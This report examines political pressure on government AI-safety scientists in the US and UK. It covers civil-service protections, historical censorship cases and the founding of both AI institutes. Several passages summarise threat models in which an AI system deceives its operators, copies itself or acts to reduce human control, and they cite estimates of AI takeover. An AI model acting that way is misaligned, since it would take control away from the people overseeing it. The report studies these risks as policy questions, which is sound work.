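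Defenders of the order say it makes government science easier to check. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* promised to publish the data and methods behind its decisions as far as the law permits, and to keep ideology out of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* replied that familiar scientific terms hid an attack on the policies that protect researchers from politicians. The standards are hard to object to, but the critics have a better case on enforcement. An official who answers to a political appointee can now decide whether a scientist described uncertainty properly, and the penalties include dismissal.

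The order could matter more for forecasts of AI risk than for test results. It requires agencies to be open about their assumptions and about the likelihood of the scenarios they use (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *White House OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science*). One of its examples of bad practice is the use of a worst-case climate scenario. A forecast of loss of control depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test well. Ben could comply by giving a wide range and explaining how he got it, but a manager who did not want the forecast published could cite the same requirement as a reason to withhold it.

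### Job security

How much Ben risks by speaking also depends on his type of appointment. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a federal employee sue his superior for damages over retaliation for speech, because the civil service system already gave him a remedy. Employees with a First Amendment complaint usually have to rely on that system, and it protects some of them much better than others:

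- Career employees who have finished probation have the strongest protection. To dismiss them, an agency normally has to give notice and reasons and let them reply. They can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases.
- Probationary employees, the group most exposed in the dismissals of 2025, can lose their jobs with little procedure and have few grounds for appeal. Under an order of April 2025, their agency must also certify that keeping them serves the public interest.
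- Term employees have a fixed end date, and the agency needs no special reason to let the appointment lapse.
- Excepted employees enter outside the normal competitive system. An archived page from NIST mentions experts, students, faculty members and non-citizens. Many of them gain full appeal rights only after two years.

NIST filled the biologist's post through a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. According to the job notice, the new employee might have to serve a probationary period. The post is also outside any union bargaining unit, so its holder cannot rely on a union contract for extra protection.

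Trump has added another category, *Schedule Policy/Career*, for career posts that influence policy. People in these posts are still hired on merit, but the government can dismiss them at will, without giving a reason. Trump first created the category in 2020 as Schedule F, Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived it on returning to office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, issued a rule for it that took effect on 9 March 2026. Trump moved the first posts into the category on 3 June through the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026).

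That order covered about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had first estimated. Its appendix lists four position descriptions at NIST, all for policy advisers of various ranks, but does not name the AI centre or specify which parts of NIST the advisers work in. A policy adviser at the centre could therefore be on the list, but an evaluator like Ben almost certainly is not.

The list could grow. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, expects more transfers and suspects that the administration started small to help its case in court. But an administration official told reporters that the president wanted to focus on the most senior posts and had no current plans to add others, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. Bednar found epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists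 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among the transfers, so having a scientific job doesn't guarantee exclusion. To add evaluators, the commerce secretary would have to argue to OPM that their work shapes policy, and the president would have to agree. That argument would be easier to make about an evaluator who briefs other agencies than about one who only runs tests.

The administration's main argument for the schedule is democratic accountability, meaning that an elected president needs senior officials who will carry out his policies. The White House order also cites evidence that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised that there would be no loyalty tests, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Everett Kelley,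 president of the largest federal employees' union, answered that staff who had felt safe reporting waste and abuse would now be afraid to speak.

Kupor also denied that the schedule interferes with whistleblower protection. Under the schedule, however, the employing agencies enforce that protection instead of the Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) objected that an agency's own general counsel, who may be a political appointee, could end up deciding whether the agency had retaliated. A policy adviser at the centre who reported the suppression of Ben's results would have reason to worry about that.

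The schedule appears to have remained in force through autumn 2026, while unions and advocacy groups challenged it in court. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that the schedule takes away protections Congress granted. Bednar thinks the challengers have serious arguments, including that the government cannot remove job protection without notice and a hearing, but expects the Supreme Court to be less sympathetic.

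A separate dispute could affect Ben more than the schedule does. The administration has dismissed some officials directly under the president's Article II constitutional powers, bypassing civil service law. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a New York district judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's theory (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts accepted that theory, some career employees could lose their protection without appearing on any list. It is unclear whether the theory would extend to an ordinary scientist.

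### Comparison with the United Kingdom

Ben can say more as a private citizen than Anna can. If he gave notice and added a disclaimer, he could sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, or write that Congress has been wrong not to legislate. Anna would need permission to sign the letter and would have to avoid criticising her own ministers' policy. She has a right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, but in *Ahmed v United Kingdom* (1998) the European Court of Human Rights upheld broad limits on the political activities of senior local officials. What they may say at work differs less, since managers in both countries can leave a forecast out of an official report.

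Politicians can appoint or dismiss people in more government posts in the US than in the UK. The federal government had about 4,000 political appointees before the June order, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026), and the order roughly tripled the number of people the government can dismiss at will. British ministers influence some senior appointments, but they have no comparable schedule that lets them dismiss career officials without giving a reason.

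## Earlier disputes over what government scientists may say, 2006 to 2020

Both institutes are too young to have a long record of disputes over what their staff may say, but older agencies have one. In disputes over climate change, illegal drugs and a hurricane forecast, a minister, a president or a political appointee disliked what a scientist had said in public. Each dispute led to an inquiry or new rules.

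### James Hansen and NASA's press office

In 2005 James Hansen ran the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a NASA climate laboratory in New York. On 6 December he told a conference of geophysicists that warming of two to three degrees could raise sea levels by 25 metres, and made clear that he was not speaking for NASA. The same day his laboratory posted figures showing 2005 as the warmest year in a century. Within ten days, NASA's press office had refused to let National Public Radio interview him and told his laboratory to clear all interviews and web postings with headquarters. The New York Times reported his complaints of censorship in January 2006, and 14 senators later asked NASA's inspector general to investigate.

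The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the press office, which political appointees ran, had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave the public. The investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and searched six computers. The appointees said the scientists' drafts were too technical and badly written. The investigators found the scientists more believable, partly because the office had changed drafts without consulting the people who wrote them. One official also denied receiving an email that recorded his instructions about monitoring Hansen, but his computer showed that someone had read it on his device and forwarded it.

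Most of the interference affected the wording, timing and prominence of news releases. When researchers found that a Greenland glacier had nearly doubled its speed, NASA headquarters turned their press release into a media advisory, which national news outlets would probably ignore. A press officer added phrases such as "but this is not certain" to a draft on shrinking Arctic ice. A senior scientist helped restore the draft almost to its original form, but by then NASA had missed its deadline. The press office also held back news from a pollution-monitoring satellite until after the 2004 election. The investigators could prove only one outright refusal to publish a release, about a study of how leaks from hydrogen fuel cells might damage the ozone layer. President Bush was promoting hydrogen cars at the time.

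The research itself was unharmed, but newspaper readers would have heard less about climate change. None of the 287 authors surveyed at four NASA centres had experienced suppression of their research or knew of anyone who had. Hansen gave about 20 media interviews between December 2005 and February 2006. The investigators found no direct evidence that anyone outside NASA had edited or approved NASA's press releases, although the press office consulted the White House before it cancelled the release on hydrogen.

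Some scientists toned down their own drafts because they expected headquarters to do it anyway. One local press officer told a scientist that a release linking smog to Arctic warming would be a "waste of time", so they settled for a web page. Scientists also sometimes overestimated the role of politics, because even people inside an agency can find it hard to tell scientific editing from censorship. Other scientists at headquarters had made some of the changes, but those whose work was edited did not always know who had done it and feared political motives.

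NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, issued a new media policy in March 2006. It barred press officers from changing scientific data, let scientists talk to journalists about their work and set up a way to resolve disputes. The inspector general knew of no complaints of suppression under the policy through 2007. But Griffin was less willing to act against the officials involved. Two days after the inspector general's report came out, he told SpaceNews that he had "full confidence" in his press secretary, David Mould.

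### David Nutt and the drugs council

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. In a lecture published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, arguing that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt maintained that he had been discussing scientific evidence, and several council members resigned in protest.

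Both men had a reasonable point. Toxicity and death rates are measurable, but ranking drugs by harm also depends on how much weight one gives to addiction, crime or damage to families. Nutt had also criticised the legal classification itself, which was for ministers to decide. But an adviser on drug harms would be of little use to the public if he could not compare those harms in a lecture.

The principles for scientific advice that followed in March 2010 protect independent advisers, but not civil servants such as Anna. Under the principles, ministers should not prejudge advice and should explain their reasons when they reject it. Ministers and advisers should also not undermine mutual trust, wording vague enough for a minister to use against another outspoken adviser.

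### Hurricane Dorian

The third dispute arose in the Commerce Department, which also houses the US centre. On 1 September 2019 President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit several states, including Alabama. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon tweeted that the state would not be affected. On 4 September Trump showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had used a marker pen to extend the storm's possible path into Alabama. On 6 September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms.

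Two inquiries reported in 2020. At NOAA's request, a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration examined the complaints. It found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its former communications director, Julie Kay Roberts, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy by helping to issue the statement without consulting the Birmingham forecasters. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that department officials had led the drafting after the White House demanded a correction or an explanation. But NOAA's policy did not cover those officials. Jacobs kept his job, and Trump nominated him to lead NOAA again in 2025.

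The NOAA statement had some technical basis. Earlier forecasts had given a small part of Alabama a slight chance of tropical-storm-force winds, and "no impact" is a stronger claim than "very unlikely". But the Birmingham forecasters were trying to prevent a needless panic, and officials criticised their wording only because it contradicted the president. An official could easily do the same with an AI forecast, citing a real uncertainty for a political reason.

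### Two surveys of government scientists

Individual cases cannot show how common such pressure is. After several reports that Canadian departments had stopped scientists from speaking to journalists, the scientists' largest union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), hired a polling firm to survey its members. PIPSC published the results as *The Big Chill* (2013). In November 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, hired Iowa State University to survey federal scientists, and the survey went to scientists at 16 agencies in early 2018. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) describes the method, and the group's *Science under President Trump* (2018) gives the results.

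| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Trade union | Advocacy group |
| Period | 5 to 19 June 2013 | 12 February to 26 March 2018 |
| People invited | 15,398 | 63,248 |
| Responses | 4,069 | 4,211 |
| Response rate | 26% | 6.67% of those eligible |

The best-known Canadian figure is that 90% of scientists did not feel they could speak to the media "freely and without constraints" about their work. Almost all British civil servants would have to give the same answer, because they need a minister's authorisation for media contact. A more useful figure is that managers or press staff had stopped 37% from answering a question from the public or the media in the previous five years. Half knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment, though many may have been thinking of the same few cases.

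PIPSC also reported that 24% of respondents had "often" or "sometimes" been asked to remove or alter technical information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons. That figure includes requests from companies and campaigners, and it falls to 19% if only requests from managers and politically appointed staff are counted. The 24% excludes a separate 19% who chose "rarely", so about 43% had received at least one such request from some source.

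In the US survey, 18% of respondents at agencies that work on climate change said that someone had asked them to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work, and 20% had avoided the phrase or the subject without explicit orders. In the National Park Service, 47% had received such a request, and one employee described instructions to avoid the words even in internal project proposals.

These percentages describe the people who replied, who may differ from those who did not. Scientists with a grievance had more reason to spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire, which would raise the figures, but frightened scientists may not have replied, which would lower them. Some recipients told Iowa State that they needed a supervisor's permission or that their agency forbade unofficial surveys. The 703 Americans who avoided the subject without being asked to were only about 1% of everyone invited,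 so the true share could be far below 20%, or above it. The Canadian results are firmer because about a tenth of all the scientists invited reported having been stopped from answering a question, which sets a minimum even if this had never happened to anyone who did not reply. The union's stated margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, not differences between those who replied and those who did not.

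Problems with the address list also help explain the low US response rate. The list for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no job titles, and its 14,899 names exceeded the agency's reported staff of 14,162. Many recipients were probably not scientists or no longer worked there. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledged in *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* (Carter, 2018) that the rate was unusually low.

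Both sponsors had an interest in the results. The Canadian union represents its members against the government it was criticising. The US group opened its report by calling the administration's science record "abysmal", and its staff developed the questions with Iowa State. Tampering is unlikely because a university collected the answers, but the invitations named the sponsor, which could have affected who replied.

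The US report also gets some respondent counts wrong. It says that 632 respondents from the EPA named poor leadership as a barrier to science-based decisions, but Larson and Connor counted only 449 respondents from that agency. Respondents could pick up to three barriers, so the report probably counts choices instead of people. The same error would explain why it gives 2,266 respondents as 20% of a sample of 4,211. The figures on climate change do not have this problem.

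### Changes between administrations

*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed study, compared the 2018 survey answers with those from earlier surveys. A single survey could not show whether one president was worse than another, since scientists may complain about all of them. Reports of political interference and a bad working environment had risen at the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

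This difference is evidence that respondents were not simply expressing dislike of Trump, which should have raised complaints everywhere. One FDA scientist expected to disagree with much of the commissioner's politics but called him competent. The study still shares the survey's weaknesses. Its authors worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists or Iowa State, and a change in who chose to reply could look like a change in working conditions. *Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023), a later survey by the same group, found improvements at six agencies under President Biden.

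Researchers outside government also censor themselves, sometimes over threats that are never carried out. In 2003 members of Congress questioned grants from the National Institutes of Health, many of them for research on sexual behaviour. The agency received a list of more than 250 grants, defended the research and cancelled none of it. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the 162 researchers involved and got 82 replies. About half of those who replied now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from new applications, and about a quarter had reframed or dropped studies. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". That researcher's subject and opinions were the same as before, but anyone searching the grant titles would have thought the subject had changed.

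### How pressure worked and whether anyone enforced the rules

Nobody in the Hansen, Nutt or Dorian disputes altered the underlying research or the official forecasts. At NASA and NOAA, officials controlled what the agency told the public, and in Britain the home secretary dismissed an adviser over a lecture. At NASA, much of the effect came from staff anticipating what headquarters would do. Findings can also come under pressure, as they did when Canadian scientists were asked to alter technical information. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that in 2018 the White House delayed a US study of the health effects of industrial chemicals in drinking water after officials worried about a "public relations nightmare".

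Integrity policies helped investigators more than they deterred officials. In the Dorian case, the panel used the policy to find a violation, but the agency's head faced little consequence. Many scientists seem to have expected this. In the 2018 survey, 64% agreed that their agency followed its integrity policy, but only 42% would report a breach and trust the agency to handle it fairly. A policy that works well for ordinary scientific disputes can still fail when a political appointee breaks it.

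### Where the comparison with AI fails

By 2005 the great majority of climate scientists agreed that human emissions were warming the planet. They had models and long temperature records to check them against. When a press officer added "this is not certain" to a statement about melting ice, he made the science look weaker than it was. Experts on AI disagree much more. Their published estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from below 1% to above 50%, and there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. Adding the same words to Anna's figure of 20% would be accurate, and she would probably have written them herself.

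A government can therefore decline to endorse Anna's 20% without suppressing a finding, since it could reasonably worry that the public would mistake one employee's estimate for an official measurement. Her other number, seven of ten self-copying tasks, is much more like the glacier's speed. If a press officer withheld that result because ministers were courting AI companies, the NASA case would be a close precedent. The hard cases fall between these two, such as the claim that self-copying ability is rising fast enough to worry about. Like Nutt's ranking of drugs, that claim combines measurements with a judgement about what matters.

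A government could also misuse disagreement among experts by publishing low estimates of the danger and withholding high ones. It could not defend that choice by saying the question was unsettled. To detect this selection, an outsider would have to know which estimates the government had rejected, and rejected drafts rarely become public without an inquiry.

An inspector would also find such a case harder to judge at either AI institute than at NASA. The law that created NASA requires it to give its results "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination", and the inspector general judged the press office by that standard. Neither AI institute has a similar statutory duty of its own. NASA's climate scientists could still publish in journals when the press office blocked them, whereas the AI institutes often test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. If a manager withholds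 one of those results, the scientist may have no other lawful way to publish it.

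## The founding years, 2023 to 2024: what the institutes said about extreme risk

In 2023 and 2024 the politicians in charge of both institutes wanted the public to hear about extreme risks from AI. The institutes' scientists were in a very different position from the NASA researchers whose press office had played down climate change. These two years are the natural baseline for judging how much the institutes' language later changed, but politicians influenced the founding documents too.

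### Hogarth's warnings and the Frontier AI Taskforce

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, and wanted it to become the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, became its chair in June. Markson reports in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* that the taskforce was first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed in September.

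Two months earlier, Hogarth had warned in a Financial Times article, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), that a superintelligent computer able to develop by itself could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He wrote that companies were racing to build one without knowing how to do it safely and without democratic oversight. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

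Hogarth also sketched a much stricter policy he called "The Island". Experts could work on God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Governments would ban such work everywhere else, and nobody could sell the results until they were provably safe. He wanted governments to tackle present harms, such as bias, at the same time as the extreme risks. He owned a small stake in Anthropic, but wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that added to the race.

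A civil servant like Anna would have needed permission to sign the pause letter, but Hogarth signed it as a private investor, before he got a government post. His appointment shows that Sunak's government was at least comfortable with a chair who held these views, and it may have wanted one. Ministers didn't necessarily agree with him, though, and could have chosen him because he knew the AI companies and their investors well.

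### The October 2023 paper on frontier risks

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms included false information, disruption to jobs and bias. Misuse covered cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, and biological and chemical weapons.

The paper described two ways in which people could lose control. In the first, people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or risky. In the second, an AI system acts to reduce human control. The system would need a disposition to do so, which could come from a malicious instruction or an unintended goal, and the ability to overcome human countermeasures. According to the paper, AI systems showed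 early signs of relevant abilities, such as deceiving people in simple games, but these were not yet enough to pose a significant risk. No AI system at the time could copy itself and survive on the internet unaided, though some could do parts of the task.

The paper gave no probability of its own for these risks. It reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others saw a real possibility of a permanent catastrophe. It also stated that it was not government policy and did not represent the views of its eight outside reviewers, who included the American researcher Paul Christiano. Attributing each opinion to experts let the government raise the subject without committing itself to an estimate.

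Ministers chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's two areas of focus, as set out in the UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit*. The government said it was not minimising wider societal risks, and pointed to work on them in other international forums.

### The UK institute's founding document

Sunak announced the institute in a speech to the Royal Society in October 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the government's plans for it on 2 November in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that some of the risks were contentious, but quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

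The department listed four areas that the first tests would probably cover:

- *Dual-use capabilities*: whether a model could help people commit cybercrime, run large disinformation campaigns, or obtain biological or chemical weapons.
- *Societal impacts*: bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- *System safety and security*: how well a model's safeguards withstand people who try to break them.
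- *Loss of control*: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. Testers might also track how far AI systems could help build more powerful ones.

The department also defined "AI safety" and "AI security" before ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating almost any kind of harm from AI. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. The institute's scope included both, but safety was much broader. If the institute had worked only on security as the department defined it in 2023, it would have had no reason to test whether a model could help make a weapon.

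The department expected the institute's work to encourage the use of AI, because people would more readily adopt safer technology. Economic growth was therefore part of the case for the institute from the start. The department did not intend the institute to certify any model as safe.

Hogarth stayed on as chair, but the founding document was much more cautious than his essay. The department wrote that "some experts are concerned" that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, possibly with catastrophic and permanent consequences. The document proposed neither a pause nor an Island. Hogarth had probably not changed his mind in the seven months between the two. A paper that a minister presents to Parliament has a different purpose from an investor's essay, so even at the founding, the official text was a poor guide to the chair's views.

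The AI Safety Institute had staff working on societal harms. In its third progress report, in early 2024, it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts. By then it had hired 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before release.

### The executive order and the US institute

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its opening lines list fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Loss of control appears in the technical definition of the powerful models that the order covers most closely, which lists evading "human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation as one of their dangerous abilities. In a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre called all three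 national security risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", though he thought early signs of the abilities had appeared. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in London on 1 November, the first day of Sunak's summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. A Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023) described British officials as unconcerned by the speech, though one said they would prefer guests not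 to leave early.

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She came from the White House, where she worked on economic policy and was, by her own account, a driving force behind the executive order. In May, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarised the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The three goals were to advance the science, spread good practice and support cooperation between institutions. The summary covered gaps in measurement and testing more than particular dangers. Its wording also made unusually clear who was directing a scientific programme, describing the vision as the department's approach "under President Biden's leadership".

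Kelly was more specific about the dangers. In her June slides, *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), she gave the testers an initial focus on capabilities that could threaten national security. In a July interview at the think tank CSIS, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she discussed new draft guidance for developers on deliberate misuse. Her examples were faked images of events, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. When the interviewer raised the letter calling for a pause, which Hogarth had signed but she had not, Kelly answered that safety drives innovation because it leads people to trust and adopt AI.

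| Risk | UK founding document, November 2023 | US order and officials' statements, October 2023 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Priority for tests | Harris's speech and the draft misuse guidance |
| Cyberattacks | Priority for tests | Harris's speech and the draft misuse guidance |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority for tests | Opening of the order and Harris's speech |
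| False or faked content | Priority for tests | Opening of the order, Harris's speech and the draft misuse guidance |
| Harm to jobs | Mentioned in the foreword | Opening of the order |
| Loss of control | Priority for tests | Definition of powerful models in the order |

The US testing programme was already narrower in scope than the American speeches. Harris spoke about healthcare algorithms and wrongful imprisonment, but Kelly's testers began with national security. Comparing the US institute's 2025 remit only with Harris's speech would therefore exaggerate how much the testing changed.

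### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He was also well known for taking extreme risk seriously. In an online post in April 2023, he had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, close to Anna's 20% for a catastrophe.

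In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the US institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe, which critics say draws attention from harms that can already be measured, such as bias. The appointment reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day.

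The evidence for a staff "revolt" was thin, though some staff probably did object. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it quoted no letter or named objector. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not answered its questions when the article appeared.

The department answered the complaints only indirectly. On 16 April Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety and named four other senior staff. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* quoted her calling the new leaders "the best in their fields" and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, saying she was "very pleased" to welcome them. Neither mentioned the complaints. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) described Christiano's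 job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models that raise national security concerns.

Both sides could claim to be defending neutrality. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and a head of safety who already expects disaster might choose tests that are likely to find signs of it. But the post was not political, and rejecting a qualified scientist because of his beliefs would also have breached neutrality. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about evaluating hypothetical risks, and wanted the department to keep appointments true to science. But he also told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that the executive order required, and wrote elsewhere that quick hiring deserved praise given the order's tight deadlines.

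Kaufman's ideal of neutral competence doesn't settle the dispute, because it was meant to guard against party loyalty and Christiano's commitment was to a view about the future. Publishing his test methods so that a sceptic could repeat them would be a better safeguard against bias. The complaint about procedure was stronger in principle, since a cabinet secretary who picks someone for a non-political job and hurries him past the usual checks sets a bad precedent whatever the candidate believes. However, the claim that this happened rests on anonymous sources.

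### How political support affected what staff could say

The executive order and the UK founding document appeared within four days of each other, and officials in both countries had access to much the same published research. Yet the British government made loss of control one of its summit's two themes, while most of Harris's examples were of people AI was already harming. The difference probably came from politicians' priorities rather than a disagreement between British and American scientists about the evidence.

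Political support also made extreme risk easier for staff to talk about. Suppose Anna had joined the UK institute in December 2023 and asked for clearance to give a talk on how self-copying by AI systems could lead to loss of control. She could have shown her manager that the technology secretary had just presented the same concern to Parliament, and her manager would have found it hard to call the subject politically awkward. Her 20% estimate would still have been hard to clear, because the government had not endorsed any figure.

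A colleague who thought loss of control was science fiction might have been less comfortable in those years. The prime minister had staked part of his international reputation on the subject, and an official who publicly called it a distraction would have been criticising ministers' policy. The founding documents are therefore not a record of what scientists say without outside influence. If an institute later mentions extreme risk less often, the cause may be new pressure, the end of earlier encouragement, or both.

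### The UK change of government in July 2024

The UK institute published its first results from tests of leading models on 20 May 2024. Two days later, as a second international AI summit was ending in Seoul, Sunak called a general election. The usual pre-election restrictions then applied until the vote on 4 July, which would explain any lack of new warnings in those weeks.

Labour won the election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but did not include an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, promised a law within the next year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

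The institute's published account of the risks changed little in the rest of 2024. In October it opened a grant programme on protecting society from AI, which Conservative ministers had announced in May. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute had invited applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in systems for transport and emergency services. In November the UK and US institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Most of those subjects had been on the British list since Sunak was prime minister.

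The simplest explanation for this continuity is that leaders of both main British parties took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Hogarth also remained chair. Labour had been in office for seven months when Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name and bias from its remit in February 2025, so the change of party alone cannot explain his decision.

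## The US institute after the change of administration, January to June 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The US institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST and could run it without the order. But the administration did not announce its plans for the institute until 3 June. In the meantime, the director left, many of the staff expected to lose their jobs, and outside research partners received new terms.

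### Trump's orders and the director's departure

The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its 2024 platform, arguing that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The party wanted AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He called for AI systems free from "ideological bias" and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. He did not mention the institute in the order, so its staff had to guess what the review meant for them. NIST later cited Trump's order as a basis for its work with outside partners.

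Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quotes her LinkedIn post, in which she called the institute's future "bright" and its mission "vital" but gave no reason for leaving. Someone closely involved in the revoked order would often leave after a change of president, even if nobody disagreed with her about AI risk. But she might have written the same polite post if the new administration had pushed her out.

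### The Paris summit

France hosted the third international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Three days before it opened, the White House confirmed that two officials from its science office would accompany Vice President JD Vance. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration had cancelled the institute staff's trips. It had also cancelled plans for officials from Homeland Security and the rest of Commerce to attend, which makes a deliberate snub to the institute less likely. The institute's absence still mattered because it had helped launch an international network of similar bodies in November 2024, whose members hoped to make progress before the summit.

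Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that governments should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may protect it from competitors. He also wanted AI to be free from ideological bias. He wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunities, though he did not reject every concern about safety.

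The US and the UK then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The French hosts had moved away from safety as a theme before Trump's officials did. They named the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its emphasis towards the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

### Threatened and actual dismissals

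On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". The plan covered probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was so new. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total the same day. It reported that some employees had received verbal notices, but some of its sources said that officials had not yet made a final decision on the scope.

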